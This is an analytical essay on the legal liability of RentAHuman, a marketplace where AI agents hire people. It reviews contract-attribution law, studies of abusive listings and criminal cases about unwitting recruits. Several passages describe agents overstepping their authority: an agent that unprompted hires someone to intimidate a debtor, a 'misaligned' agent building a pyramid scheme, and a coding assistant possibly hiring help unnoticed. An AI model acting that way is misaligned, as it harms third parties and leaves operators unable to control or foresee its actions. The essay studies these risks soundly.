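# Liability of marketplaces where AI agents hire people

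## How AI agents hire people, and the legal terms needed to judge the platform

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions itself, such as posting a task or making a payment. Agents have been able to hire people since early 2026, and RentAHuman, a marketplace built for this purpose, opened in February of that year. An agent connects to an online marketplace, posts a task that needs a human body or identity, picks a person and pays them afterwards. The platform is the business that runs the marketplace, the worker is the person who accepts a task for pay, and the operator is the person or company that runs the agent and on whose behalf it acts.

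Many of the tasks are harmless errands. Others are unlawful, or form part of something unlawful, and then a victim or a prosecutor has to find somebody to hold responsible. The operator may be anonymous or abroad, the worker may not have known what the task was for, and the agent is not a person, which leaves the platform. Lawyers call a go-between's legal responsibility for its users' wrongs intermediary liability. Courts have developed this law over several decades in cases about magazines, auction sites, classified-advertising sites and payment businesses, whose customers were people. How much of it applies when the customer is software depends a good deal on who knows what at each stage of a hire.

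### One task from start to finish

Pkg Stats' software directory page *rentahuman-mcp* reproduces RentAHuman's instructions for agents, which use fetching a parcel as a stock example. Someone with valid ID picks up a parcel from a post office and earns $35 for about an hour's work. Suppose the operator is a small workshop and the parcel holds a spare part for a broken machine. The owner tells the agent to get the part to the workshop by Friday and to spend no more than $40. The platform receives only the requests the agent then sends, not the owner's instruction.

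An agent needs an account before it can post anything. It can generate a pairing code, which a human operator enters on the website to link the two. It can also register itself with only a name and an email address and get a working key at once, without a human operator, though some functions require verification. Each installation gets a pair of cryptographic keys, from which its agent ID derives. The keys stop one agent from posing as another, but they don't identify who runs an agent. An agent can switch between several identities, so one operator's tasks can reach the platform under different names.

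The agent then posts its task as a listing, which RentAHuman calls a bounty. It posts through a channel that lets software bypass the website, either an API (an interface through which programs exchange requests) or the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. The platform learns the most at this stage. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the public listings on RentAHuman and found that each record held the title, description, location, price, time of posting, number of workers wanted and an ID for the poster. The ID's prefix shows which channel the poster used. They infer that the platform's server assigns the prefix by login type, so that a poster cannot simply choose it.

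A separate field for the type of poster was almost useless because it was set to "human" on every listing that came through a programmatic channel. Software that drives an ordinary web browser also looks like a person using the website. So the platform can tell that the parcel listing came through MCP, but not whether anybody was watching the agent at the time. The worker gets little more than the task description and cannot reliably tell even that software is involved.

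*At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026) describes how the agent then either writes directly to a suitable person or posts a listing and lets people apply. The operator can choose the worker or, in RentAHuman's words, "let your AI agent make the match". Applications, acceptances and messages all pass through the platform, so it can access the conversation unless the two sides move to another service. The platform does not receive the agent's reasons for choosing one applicant over another.

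The price of the job then goes into escrow, meaning that the platform or a third party holds the payment until the work is approved. An ordinary account gets a link to a checkout page run by Stripe, a payment processor. Enterprise accounts skip this and pay after confirming completion. Payment is probably the best clue to the operator's identity, because a card or bank account has an owner whose identity a financial business has usually checked. Payment in cryptocurrency, which Becher lists as an option, is a weaker clue. A payment also doesn't prove that a person approved the task. Sazabi, a software vendor that offers a RentAHuman connection, warns in its documentation that the operator's key "can hire workers and trigger payments" and advises leaving a read-only switch on unless the operator wants the agent to have those powers. The operator controls this switch, and a request with a valid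 key looks the same to the platform whether or not the owner of the workshop agreed to it.

The worker collects the parcel and sends proof, typically a photograph with a timestamp or location data, and the agent checks it against the task. The platform can keep a copy of anything the worker uploads to its site, but it cannot track what the agent does with the picture afterwards. This might matter a great deal if the picture shows somebody's front door, though it hardly matters for a parcel.

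Finally, the agent approves the work and the platform releases the money, minus its own cut. The platform can also release the money when nobody acts. In one example in the instructions, a job due on 1 April pays out automatically on 3 April. Opening a dispute freezes the escrow and brings in an administrator, which is the only point in the documented sequence where someone on the platform's side has to look at the task. But disputes arise from bad work, so an operator who got exactly the unlawful service it paid for has no reason to open one.

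### Who answers for the agent's acts

If the parcel arrives and the worker never gets the $35, the worker cannot sue the agent, because courts hear claims against persons and software is not a person in law. Legal persons include human beings and bodies that the law treats as persons, such as companies. A company can own assets, pay damages or a fine, and appear in court through its representatives. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a commentary by an Iranian attorney who signed up as a worker, states that no legal system recognises the hiring party as a person. A prosecutor faces the same obstacle, and serious crimes also usually require a guilty state of mind, which the law looks for in persons.

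Contract law addressed this problem long before today's AI agents. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999, has been adopted by 49 of the 50 US states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*. New York is the exception, as the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* notes. A federal statute on electronic signatures, the E-SIGN Act, also applies. Section 14 of UETA covers "electronic agents", which include simple ordering programs. Two such agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did, according to Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*. An electronic agent and an individual can also form a contract, for instance when the individual freely does something while knowing, or having reason to know, that it will cause the agent to complete the deal. A worker who accepts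 the parcel job fits that second rule fairly well.

Section 14 establishes that there can be a contract. Section 9 determines who the other party is. It attributes an electronic record to a person if the record was that person's act, and it counts the acts of a person's electronic agent as the person's own. The drafters thought of the software as a tool whose user is answerable for the results. They also foresaw programs that would learn and act autonomously, and left it to the courts to adjust the definition of "electronic agent" if such programs appeared.

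The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) returned to the problem, explicitly addressing AI, in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which it adopted in July 2024. A model law is a template that binds nobody until a state enacts it. UNCITRAL's overview of which states have adopted its texts (2026) records no enactment of this one, and the overview's columns for model laws stop at a text from 2022. The law is still useful because it carefully separates questions that people tend to treat as one.

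Article 7 covers attribution, which links an automated system's output to a person. The parties may agree on a procedure for this, including by accepting a platform's rules. If they haven't, the action is attributed to whoever uses the system to perform it. The official guide that UNCITRAL (2025) published with the law lists considerations for identifying that user, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action. For the parcel, all of them point to the workshop. Attribution can't be denied because the result was unexpected. The guide describes automated systems as tools "with no independent will or legal personality".

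An optional provision, Article 8, makes an exception for some unexpected actions by the agent. Suppose the agent offers $35,000 for the parcel job. The worker cannot rely on that offer if the workshop could not reasonably have expected it and the worker knew, or ought to have known, that the workshop did not expect it. If the offer were $60, the worker would have a good claim to the money. Under Article 10, a party that breaks a legal rule is not excused merely because it used an automated system.

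These attribution rules do not decide who is liable for a crime or an injury. UNCITRAL describes attribution as ordinarily "a preliminary step" to applying liability rules found elsewhere. Its working group considered adding a rule on how to establish what a person intended or knew when an automated system acted. One suggestion was to look at how the person had designed the system and the circumstances in which they set it running. The group dropped the proposed rule and left the matter to judges. So an operator can owe a worker $35 under a contract it never read, while it remains unclear whether the operator has the state of mind that a criminal offence requires. The Model Law also does not deal with the conduct of businesses that provide the system as a service, so the platform's legal position depends on other law.

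### Kinds of liability, and degrees of knowledge

Primary liability is responsibility for one's own wrong. Secondary liability is responsibility for someone else's wrong because of a connection with it, such as knowingly helping. A platform can face both at once. If users sell stolen goods through it, any liability it has for the sales is likely to be secondary, but it has primary liability if it moves their money without a legally required licence.

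Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that causes harm to someone to whom the defendant owed a duty of care. It is a form of primary liability even where a third party did the damage, because liability rests on the defendant's own carelessness. Whether a defendant was negligent depends largely on whether the harm was foreseeable and how burdensome precautions would have been. Strict liability does not require carelessness, so a platform would be liable for the harm even if it had screened every listing as well as anyone could. A safe harbour shields an intermediary from liability, often on conditions such as removing an unlawful listing promptly after learning of it.

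Many of these rules depend on how much the platform knew, and lawyers distinguish several degrees. Suppose a listing asks workers to collect parcels in other people's names, and complaints about it are accumulating in the platform's inbox. If nobody has opened them but a reasonable business in the platform's position would have, the platform has constructive knowledge. If a manager suspects fraud and tells the staff to leave the inbox alone, that is wilful blindness, which means deliberately avoiding confirmation of a fact one believes is probably true. Once an employee reads a complaint and finds the listing, the platform has actual knowledge, which means awareness of a specific unlawful listing or act. Intent goes beyond knowledge, and the platform would have it if its managers wanted the frauds to succeed and arranged the service to that end.

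Constructive knowledge can be enough for negligence. Convicting someone of helping a crime usually requires actual knowledge or wilful blindness, which courts often treat as equivalent to actual knowledge. Many legal systems also require an intention to help. Automation makes these levels of knowledge harder to tell apart because a company ordinarily knows things through its employees. If a filter flags a listing and no employee reads the flag, a claimant will argue that the platform had actual knowledge, and the platform will respond that its knowledge was constructive at most.

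### Three test examples

Three hypothetical cases test these rules in different ways. The first is an account-farming listing that openly asks workers to create 100 email accounts with a shared password. Mehta and Deshkumar found requests for mass account creation on RentAHuman and class them as credential fraud. The platform has nearly all the evidence it could want in the text of that one listing. It might still argue that opening accounts in bulk breaks an email provider's terms but is not in itself a crime.

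Split surveillance divides the tracking of one person's daily movements into harmless-looking errands for different workers. JURIST describes a version in which one worker notes when somebody leaves a building in the morning, another photographs an address that the same person visits in the afternoon, and a third records which car is parked outside a third address at night. No worker learns the purpose, and no single listing reveals it. The platform is the only business that holds all three listings. Whether it could reasonably have connected them depends on how the tasks came in. A computer could find the pattern if all three came from one account on one day, but may not be able to if they came from separate identities with separate payment methods.

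In agent overreach, an operator asks an agent to collect an unpaid invoice, and the agent, unprompted, hires someone to frighten the debtor. JURIST regards the gap between what a person authorised and what the machine did as a new legal problem, because no earlier tool routinely produced instructions that its own operator could not foresee. That may overstate the novelty, because although an operator could hardly predict the particular listing, an agent with a debt to recover, a budget and access to people for hire might foreseeably choose a bad method. A court could find the operator careless for giving it all three without supervision. Intent is much harder to find, because the operator never wanted the threat and the agent has no state of mind that a criminal court could use. If the listing described the task plainly, the platform had the text on its server before the operator knew about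 it.

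## RentAHuman: what is posted on a marketplace for AI agents

Nearly all the evidence about AI agents hiring people comes from one website, RentAHuman, which software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his co-founder Patricia Tani launched on 1 February 2026. According to Becher, Liteplo built it in a day and a half by having an AI model write the code. The first security incident came within days. ForkLog reported that a flaw let people impersonate other users, and that the site was running again a few hours later. Impersonation is a serious problem on such a site because the account is often the only link between a listing and its operator.

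The company then joined the spring 2026 intake of Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups and trains their founders. Y Combinator's company profile, *RentAHuman*, lists a team of three in San Francisco and names only Liteplo as founder. In the profile, the company says that besides brokering errands, it now collects data for AI and robotics companies, for example by paying people to record household chores. It says it has also tried out a laundromat managed by an AI.

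### Hundreds of thousands of profiles, a few hundred listings

The number of registered workers rose very fast and then almost levelled off. Liteplo counted 10,000 users after 48 hours, according to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*. Later in February the site advertised more than 470,000 "rentable" people, according to Futurism's *Boss Moves*. The total was about 590,000 on 11 March and 776,000 in July, when JURIST published its commentary. At the start of December RentAHuman's homepage showed 787,000, about 1.4% more than in July. These figures count profiles, which are free to create, so they are a poor guide to how many people get work.

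Becher also reported 11,300 active bounties in March, and Tani confirmed that workers had completed more than 5,500 jobs. The 11,300 figure probably exaggerates the number of separate tasks. On 20 February the homepage advertised 12,049 "total bounties", but Mehta and Deshkumar downloaded every public listing that day and got 303. One listing can ask for hundreds of workers, and the places in those 303 listings added up to exactly 12,049. This suggests that the site was counting each place as a bounty, which is a simpler explanation than Mehta and Deshkumar's suspicion that the homepage showed a total for the site's whole history. If the site was still counting this way in March, the 11,300 may have represented only a few hundred listings.

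The difference matters for negligence, because a team of three could hardly read 11,300 separate tasks but could easily read 303 in two weeks.

### Payments, badges and rules

Accounts of how workers get paid differ, mostly because they date from different months. The Decoder reported that workers were paid at launch in stablecoins, which are cryptocurrency tokens whose value tracks an ordinary currency. By 20 February, 290 of Mehta and Deshkumar's 303 listings were priced in dollars or euros and 13 in cryptocurrency, although workers' profiles still showed crypto wallet addresses. In March, Becher listed cryptocurrency, Stripe and platform credits as payment options. In July, JURIST's author found ordinary card and bank-transfer payments on the payment page. The site, built for cryptocurrency, probably added conventional payments within weeks and came to rely on them, though one user's payment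 page doesn't prove that cryptocurrency was no longer available.

The same author tried to register as a worker from Iran and got a message that bounties were not available there. So RentAHuman does automatically turn some people away because of their country, before they have done anything.

Its other main check is a badge for verified status, which cost $9.99 a month in March. Santa Cruz Works' *Rent-a-Human* cites a WIRED report that the company hoped paid verification would reduce scams, while its staff handled disputes by hand. RentAHuman's homepage advises hirers to check a worker's verification before choosing, but a worker has less information for deciding whether to trust a hirer. Mehta and Deshkumar saw a "certified" badge on several listings that they considered abusive, so the badge did not guarantee that anyone had looked at the task.

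In December 2026, RentAHuman's homepage offered a few templates and invited hirers to start with one "or post anything". Amazon Mechanical Turk, a much older marketplace for small online tasks, has stricter public rules. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* bans illegal and fraudulent uses and gives examples, such as tasks that collect workers' email addresses or phone numbers and tasks that generate referral traffic. Its *Participation Agreement* binds anyone who accesses the site, "including by automated means", and requires them to confirm that they are adults with authority to accept the terms, so an operator could not escape the rules by having an agent post the tasks. Such rules only help if someone enforces them. In February, RentAHuman publicly displayed listings that would plainly have broken Amazon's rules, whatever its own terms forbade.

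### The listings of February 2026

Mehta and Deshkumar's 303 listings date from 5 to 20 February, the site's first three weeks. People, or software that looked like people, posted 204 of them through the website. The other 99, or 32.7%, came through a programmatic channel, 47 by MCP and 52 by API. Only 28 accounts posted those 99 listings. The programmatic share was highest at launch and averaged 24.3% from 10 February onwards.

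Two coders independently marked each of the 303 listings as relevant to security or not. They then sorted the relevant ones into six classes of abuse and settled their disagreements by discussion. If they could not agree that a listing was relevant to security, they counted it as harmless. The table gives Mehta and Deshkumar's count and median price for each class.

| Class of abuse | Listings | Median price per worker | What the listings asked for |
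|---|---|---|---|
| Credential and account fraud | 8 | $13 | New email and internet-phone accounts; verified accounts on a financial platform |
| Identity proxy | 4 | $60 an hour | Posing as somebody else in job interviews and at work |
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | $10 | Photographs with location data; phone calls to check facts; finding a named person |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Follows and comments, from up to 500 workers per listing |
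| Login-code solicitation | 1 | $60 | "Assistance" with one-time passcodes |
| Referral and promotion fraud | 5 | $4 | Joining cryptocurrency exchanges through the poster's referral link and passing the identity check |

Some of these listings are as blatant as the account-farming example. One poster offered workers $15 for each Gmail account they opened and registered with Google Voice, an internet phone service, and 87 people applied. Another offered $150 in cryptocurrency for each verified account on a financial platform. Mehta and Deshkumar call this textbook recruitment of money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen funds. The most explicit identity-proxy listing offered a native English speaker $1,800 for 30 hours' work representing a supplied profile "in all interview stages and day-to-day team communications".

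The Gmail listing and the interview listing were both posted through the website, so the clearest frauds may have come from people typing into a form. A court could judge how the platform handled them without deciding anything new about software. All five referral listings, three of the five social media campaigns and most of the reconnaissance came through the programmatic channels.

Mehta and Deshkumar also looked for signs that software had written and posted the programmatic listings on its own. The busiest MCP account posted 20 listings, typically 28 seconds apart, under the names "User", "Claude" and "AnalogLabor". That is too fast for someone writing each task by hand, but a person could have prepared all 20 and had a script submit them. Another MCP account, called "Cursor Agent" after a popular code editor, posted seven software and design tasks. It is quite plausible that a coding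 assistant was outsourcing parts of its own work, possibly without the developer noticing. That would be a harmless case similar to the agent overreach example.

Other listings required workers to send their results to a web address, where software would collect them. Some of these addresses began with 127.0.0.1, which always refers to the computer using it. Mehta and Deshkumar reasonably take this as a sign that no person had checked the text. A worker who followed the instruction would have sent the results to their own computer, and the agent would not have received them.

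### Testing the figures

The six classes add up to 35 listings. Mehta and Deshkumar then tested seven simple screening rules, such as searching for words about creating accounts, and report that the rules flagged 52 listings, 51 of which were abusive. At least 16 abusive listings are therefore missing from the classification, which was supposed to include every abusive listing.

Double counting cannot explain the gap, because counting the two listings that were put in two classes only once would make the classified total smaller. The results for individual rules are also inconsistent. The paper reports 34 true hits for the rule that looked for low pay combined with many places for workers. But every identity-proxy and login-code listing was for a single worker, which leaves at most 30 classified listings that the rule could have matched. The coders may have marked more listings as relevant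 to security than they later classified as abuse, but the paper does not give this explanation. By the coders' own standards, then, between about 12% and 17% of the site's listings were abusive.

Those standards were loose in places. Seven of the 12 reconnaissance listings came from one automated system that asked workers to phone a public library and confirm its opening hours. Another listing classed as abusive asked for someone to meet a man at a door in Barcelona at 19:30 with a cold soft drink. Mehta and Deshkumar argue that a fraudster could use the same method to gather facts about a target, and that a worker couldn't tell the difference. They are right, and this is why split surveillance is hard to detect, but the same is true of almost any errand, so it isn't enough to make a particular errand abusive. Without the library calls, the six classes contain 28 listings. One of the remaining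 reconnaissance listings is much more worrying, because it asked workers to find a named person in San Francisco and approach them face to face.

The coders also agreed less than reported. Mehta and Deshkumar give a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 for the first round, where 0 means two people agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 means they always agree. But they also report 24 disagreements among the 303 listings, which limits kappa to about 0.84 at most, whichever labels the coders chose. The coders considered only about a sixth of the listings abusive, so they would often have agreed by chance that a listing was harmless. The true value is therefore probably near 0.72, which is still decent agreement.

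The paper's headline price is misleading too. The paper reports that all six kinds of abuse were available for a median of $25 per worker, but $25 is the median for the whole site, including harmless tasks. Judging by the medians for each class, the typical abusive listing paid closer to $10.

The paper's figures for applications and hires conflict. It gives the total number of applications as 50,953 in one passage and 29,953 in a table whose rows add up to that total, so the larger figure may be a typing error. It also reports that 295 of the 303 listings had found at least one worker, yet only 85 had a status of assigned, completed or partly filled. The 295 seems to be the number of places filled, which would be 2.4% of the 12,049 available, but the paper's table gives 0.8%. Whichever figure is right, very few places had led to a recorded hire.

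Posters may get work done without recording a hire. One of the two researchers applied for a job following an Instagram page, followed it, and sent a screenshot as proof. The poster never accepted the application and never paid. Mehta and Deshkumar believe that posters systematically get free work this way, because 35 of the 37 "completed" listings showed no places filled. One trial is weak evidence for that, and a poster might close a listing because it attracted nobody suitable. If the practice is common, it makes payment less useful as a point of control, because a worker can finish an unlawful task before the platform has any money in escrow to trace or stop.

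The screening rules' results, 51 true hits and one false alarm, deserve the most caution. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote the rules after labelling the listings, so they already knew what the abusive ones looked like, and they tested the rules on the same 303 listings. The results therefore do not show how well the rules would work on new listings. They present writing the rules last as a protection against circular reasoning, and it did keep the rules from shaping most of the labels. But they confirmed two borderline listings as abusive after the rules had flagged them. They also left obvious spam out of the false alarms, and none of the seven rules targeted reconnaissance, the largest class.

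A later study of RentAHuman, *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026), examined what listings ask workers to reveal as proof that they have done a job. Two coders and an adjudicator read each listing without seeing the output of the study's keyword rules. They found 241 listings that required proof of identity, of which the rules had correctly identified only about 10%. This suggests that Mehta and Deshkumar's rules would support a duty to refuse only the crudest listings. It does not refute their result, because requests for identification vary more in wording than requests for 100 Gmail accounts.

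The researchers also conclude that RentAHuman had no content moderation at the time, because listings for bulk accounts with shared passwords remained visible. However, the data feed left out hidden and deleted listings, so the researchers could not have seen any that staff had taken down. The company may have moderated badly rather than not at all. A court would want to know which, because removing even some account-farming listings would show that the company knew the problem existed.

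### How much of the hiring agents do

YeckehZaare's listings come from 31 May 2026, more than three months after Mehta and Deshkumar's. Searches of RentAHuman and a smaller rival returned 981 records, of which 779 remained after advertisements and other posts that did not request a task were removed. Of these, 676 (87%) were labelled as posted by a human, 72 (9%) as posted by an agent or bot, and 31 as "other". In February, 300 of 303 listings were labelled "human", regardless of the channel used to post them, so the label had become slightly more informative by May.

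The "agent" or "human" label on a listing was still not reliable. Users or the platform set it, and YeckehZaare told El País that nobody can verify it from the public data (Pérez Colomé, 2026, *Hire a human*). The 72 agent listings appeared under only 20 display names, and one name accounted for half of the listings. That name also appeared on 13 listings labeled "human". Different users can share a display name, but it is just as possible that one operator switched between labels.

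The two studies' figures, 33% in February and 9% in May, measure different things, so they don't show a fall. Mehta and Deshkumar counted listings by the channel through which they arrived, and YeckehZaare counted them by the label describing the poster. Someone who tells a chatbot to advertise a parcel job uses a programmatic channel but can truthfully claim to be a human hirer. Liteplo's description to Pérez Colomé covers this case: "Most listings are posted by humans who run or use agents." He added that the company can tell agents from people because users identify themselves, which confirms that the label depends on their honesty.

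Three quarters of the listings with an agent label required action in the physical world, compared with 45% of those with a human label. That would make sense if agents did their online work themselves and hired people only for the rest. YeckehZaare treats the pattern as a hypothesis because so few posters were involved and much of it came from one category, research fieldwork.

Listings also don't always lead to a hire. Posters had already cancelled 404 of the 779 listings by the time YeckehZaare collected them. Parolari (2026), in *La inteligencia artificial llevaba años amenazando con quitarnos el trabajo*, relays complaints from workers who had received hardly any offers or had trouble getting paid, and notes that RentAHuman's documentation also provides for a person to approve payments. Becher describes how Reece Rogers, a WIRED journalist, offered himself for $5 an hour and heard almost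 nothing. Start-up founders seeking publicity were often micromanaging the supposedly autonomous agents that Rogers did encounter.

Even jobs that advertise the idea of AI hiring people can be posted by a person. For an art project, the Hungarian artist Peter Weiler paid a man $70 through the site to stand in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign announcing that an AI had hired him.

No one has published a count of cases in which an agent decided by itself to hire somebody, chose the worker and released the money, but the number is probably small. For most listings on RentAHuman, a person seems to have wanted that task done, and the law on people who advertise for unlawful services fits these cases fairly well. That law is harder to apply to agent overreach, which so far looks like the rarest case.

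Workers will accept a task without learning who wants it or why. Pérez Colomé found a listing that paid €9 for walking slowly in circles outside Porto's city hall for ten minutes and filming it. Somebody did it, though the listing included no reason. It may have been another art project, but a person planning a crime at the building could have posted the same listing and obtained the same video.

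### Other marketplaces, and the lack of legal action

RentAHuman has imitators, but they have little business. When YeckehZaare searched in May, Human Pages had one listing and GoHireHumans had none. In August, Human Pages had no open listings and GoHireHumans had four. Older marketplaces for human customers make a better comparison. Mehta and Deshkumar cite research from the early 2010s which found that about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com involved abuse such as bulk account creation. The researchers defined abuse differently, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but RentAHuman's 12% to 17% is no evidence that opening a marketplace to agents made its listings unusually bad.

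No regulator or court appears to have acted against RentAHuman by early December 2026. JURIST's July commentary on who answers for a criminal task used an invented scenario and cited no case about such a marketplace. The lack of action may simply be because the site is young and has arranged few jobs. Victims may also not know that the site was involved. An employer who discovers that an impostor attended the interviews, or an email provider that finds a hundred false accounts, would have to trace the worker to learn where the job was advertised.

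## People hired for crimes they did not know about

Police who trace a worker may find that the worker did not know what the job was for. This complicates any case against the platform as well, because secondary liability usually requires that someone else committed a crime. The unwitting worker lacks a guilty mind, and the AI agent that chose the act is not a legal person. The remaining candidate is the agent's operator, who may have intended all, part or none of what happened.

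### The poisoned apple

English judges faced a version of this problem in the sixteenth-century case of Saunders and Archer, which Krook (2026) retells in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*. Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and gave the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder and treated his wife as an innocent agent, a person who carries out someone else's crime without knowing it. (The term has nothing to do with AI agents.) The law treats the person behind an innocent agent as the principal, meaning the one who committed the crime, rather than as a helper. Because Saunders had not meant to kill the child, the judges also had to transfer his intention from his wife to the child.

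Krook does not discuss the second defendant, Archer, who is at least as relevant to AI agents. Archer had advised Saunders to poison his wife. The judges held that Archer was not an accessory to the child's murder, because he had helped with a plan to kill the wife and the child's death was a different killing. Someone who assists one crime is not automatically guilty of another that results from it.

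Krook applies the innocent agent rule to an AI agent that hires five workers to prepare a terrorist attack. One buys fertiliser, one buys a backpack, one rents storage space, one finds out where a big sporting event will be held and one buys tickets for it. Each errand is legal, and a worker who knows only about their own errand is innocent. The operator who planned the attack is still guilty, however many people and programs they act through. US federal law reaches much the same result by punishing as a principal anyone who wilfully causes another person to do something that would be a crime if the person causing it did it directly.

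The rule only works if a guilty person is behind the hiring. If the operator knew no more than the worker, there is no principal, and a platform ordinarily can't be an accessory. The platform can then be liable only for its own wrong, such as negligence.

An innocent person can still be tried. In Cogan and Leak, another of Krook's examples, from the 1970s, a husband led a friend to believe that his wife consented to sex with the friend. A jury convicted the friend of rape, and the Court of Appeal later quashed his conviction but upheld the husband's. Krook incorrectly writes that prosecutors did not charge the friend.

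### The killing of Kim Jong-nam

On 13 February 2017, Siti Aisyah, from Indonesia, and Doan Thi Huong, from Vietnam, smeared the nerve agent VX on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at an airport in Kuala Lumpur. He died soon afterwards. Both women said they thought they were doing paid work for a prank show.

Malaysian prosecutors charged both women with murder, which then carried a mandatory death sentence. In March 2019, just as the defence was due to present its case, they dropped the charge against Aisyah without giving a reason, the Lowy Institute noted. They refused to do the same for Huong, but a few weeks later offered her a lesser charge of causing hurt by dangerous means, with a maximum of ten years. The judge told her she was "a very lucky person today", according to BenarNews' *Murder Charge Dropped for Second Defendant in Killing of Kim Jong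 Nam* (2019). She pleaded guilty and received three years and four months, counted from her arrest. Her lawyer expected her to leave prison within about a month, after a reduction for good behaviour, the Jersey Evening Post (2019) reported.

No court decided whether the prank story was true. Huong's plea suggests she knew she would hurt the man, but anyone facing a mandatory death sentence has good reason to plead guilty to a lesser charge, whatever they knew. The two women gave similar accounts, but only Huong was convicted. Both had already spent two years in custody. The charge against Huong also mentioned four other people, who were still at large according to The Sun Daily. Krook warns that police who cannot identify an AI agent's operator will have a strong incentive to hold the worker responsible, and something similar seems to have happened here without any AI.

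### The Leyton warehouse fire

*Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (Central Criminal Court, 2025), the sentencing remarks of Mrs Justice Cheema-Grubb, details what the people in a chain of recruits knew. Dylan Earl, then 20, joined a Telegram channel of the Wagner Group, a Russian state-linked military company that Britain has banned as a terrorist organisation. Anonymous profiles offered him money for "missions". The first successful mission was a fire at two warehouse units in Leyton, east London, whose occupants shipped aid and satellite equipment to Ukraine.

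Earl gave the job to Jake Reeves, who recruited his friend Nii Mensah. Mensah brought in Jakeem Rose and Ugnius Asmena, and Asmena found a driver. On the night of 20 March 2024, Rose splashed petrol around the warehouse and lit it while Mensah livestreamed it to Earl. Flats stood five metres from the warehouse wall, and a lorry driver was in his vehicle nearby. Nobody was hurt, but the fire caused about £1.3 million of damage.

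Prosecutors charged eight men, and Telegram was not a defendant. The table combines the judge's remarks with the verdicts reported in Counter Terrorism Policing's *Group convicted after Russian-ordered arson attack in London*.

| Defendant and role | What he knew before the fire | Outcome | Total sentence, including time on licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earl, organiser | The target and who wanted it burned | Pleaded guilty to aggravated arson, preparing further attacks, and drug and money offences | 23 years |
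| Reeves, recruiter | That it was arson, but not that it was for a foreign power | Pleaded guilty to aggravated arson and later agreeing to take money from a foreign intelligence service | 13 years |
| Mensah, recruiter who filmed the fire | That it was arson, but not its purpose | Guilty of aggravated arson | 10 years |
| Rose, who lit the fire | That it was arson, but not its purpose | Guilty of aggravated arson; admitted carrying a knife | 9 years 10 months |
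| Asmena, who waited in the car | That it was arson, but not its purpose | Guilty of aggravated arson | 8 years |
| Paul English, driver | By his account, a paid driving job | Not guilty of aggravated arson | None |
| Ashton Evans, Earl's drug contact | Part of the target's postcode | Guilty of failing to report planned attacks in Mayfair, not guilty over Leyton; admitted a drug offence | 10 years |
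| Dmitrijus Paulauskas, Reeves's friend | Prosecutors alleged that he knew of the plans | Not guilty of failing to report them | None |

Reeves told a probation officer that somebody online had described the target as a "bad person". Such ignorance did not protect the men who set the fire from conviction, because they knew they were committing arson. Mensah and Rose admitted simple arson but denied the aggravated offence, which covers people who are reckless about endangering life. The jury convicted them of the aggravated offence, and the prosecution did not have to prove that they wanted anyone to get hurt.

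Their lawyers also argued that the fire's terrorist purpose should not count against men who had not known about it. Cheema-Grubb disagreed, and gave the example of a burglar hired to steal a locked briefcase. The briefcase might hold an attendant's lunch or a gravely ill person's medicine, and the burglar "takes the briefcase as he finds it". The terrorist connection made the offence more serious for all of the men, but less so for those who had not known about it. The separate rule on crimes committed for foreign powers is narrower, applying only to people who know, or ought reasonably to know, of the foreign power.

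English, the driver, told police that he was paid to drive the others, according to Al Jazeera's *UK court convicts 3 men of arson*. *Roehampton Man Cleared of Involvement in Wagner Group Attack* (2025) reports that the prosecution never alleged that he knew about the hostile foreign power. The judge later said he had been acquitted of "knowing involvement". His job, driving some men across London at night, is about the closest this case comes to a harmless-looking errand from an online marketplace.

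An Old Bailey jury later made a similar distinction when it convicted Roman Lavrynovych of damaging property by fire but acquitted him of intending to endanger life, according to Garden Court Chambers' *Acquittal on key charges in Prime Minister arson attack case*. The fires were at a house and a car linked to the British prime minister, Keir Starmer. Lavrynovych's barrister, who belongs to those chambers, had called him a "complete and utter foot soldier".

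Earl's anonymous contacts described targets, offered prices and criticised the result, all of which an AI agent could do. They also refused to pay the full fee because the work was clumsy. Earl said he got €5,000 in cryptocurrency, and there is no evidence that Mensah got the £20,000 he said Reeves had offered him. A platform that checked for crime only when it released payments would have found this one after it had been committed.

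### Krook's twenty outcomes

Krook considers five scenarios, mostly under English law, and asks whether each of four parties would be criminally liable. In the first, a user (his word for the operator) tells an agent to "make me lots of money", and it sets up an illegal pyramid scheme with the help of hired workers. In the second, the user deliberately has the agent help with a bank robbery. The third involves a user nobody can identify, the fourth a group of users, and the fifth a network of agents that instruct one another.

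| Krook's scenario | Operator | AI agent | Developer | Worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned agent | No | No | No | Depends on knowledge |
| Criminal user | Yes | No | Possibly, if negligent | Depends on knowledge |
| Unknown user | No | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Group of users | Depends on intent | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Many agents | Depends on intent | No | Very unlikely | Depends on knowledge |

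Krook counts a party as clearly liable in one of these 20 outcomes and not liable in nine. In the other ten, liability depends on knowledge, intent or negligence. Each outcome covers one party in one scenario, so when one party is not liable, another may still be, and the worker might be liable in every scenario. Five of the nine come from including the AI agent as a party, which no court could convict.

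That leaves four. One is the unknown user, whom Krook marks as not liable even though in his table this person asks for a crime. The law already covers this person, but the police can't find them, and better records of who is hiring might be enough to fix that. Another is the developer in the network of agents, whom Krook considers very unlikely to be liable, but not immune. The other two are the operator and the developer of the misaligned agent.

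Krook's table records no intent for that operator and therefore no liability. That conclusion is too hasty, because recklessness is enough for some offences in English law, such as assault and arson. People are reckless if they are aware of a risk and unreasonably take it. An operator who has already seen an agent hire people for dubious jobs, and then gives it a bigger budget, might well be reckless. Krook discusses recklessness mainly as a matter for law reform, so it doesn't affect this part of his count.

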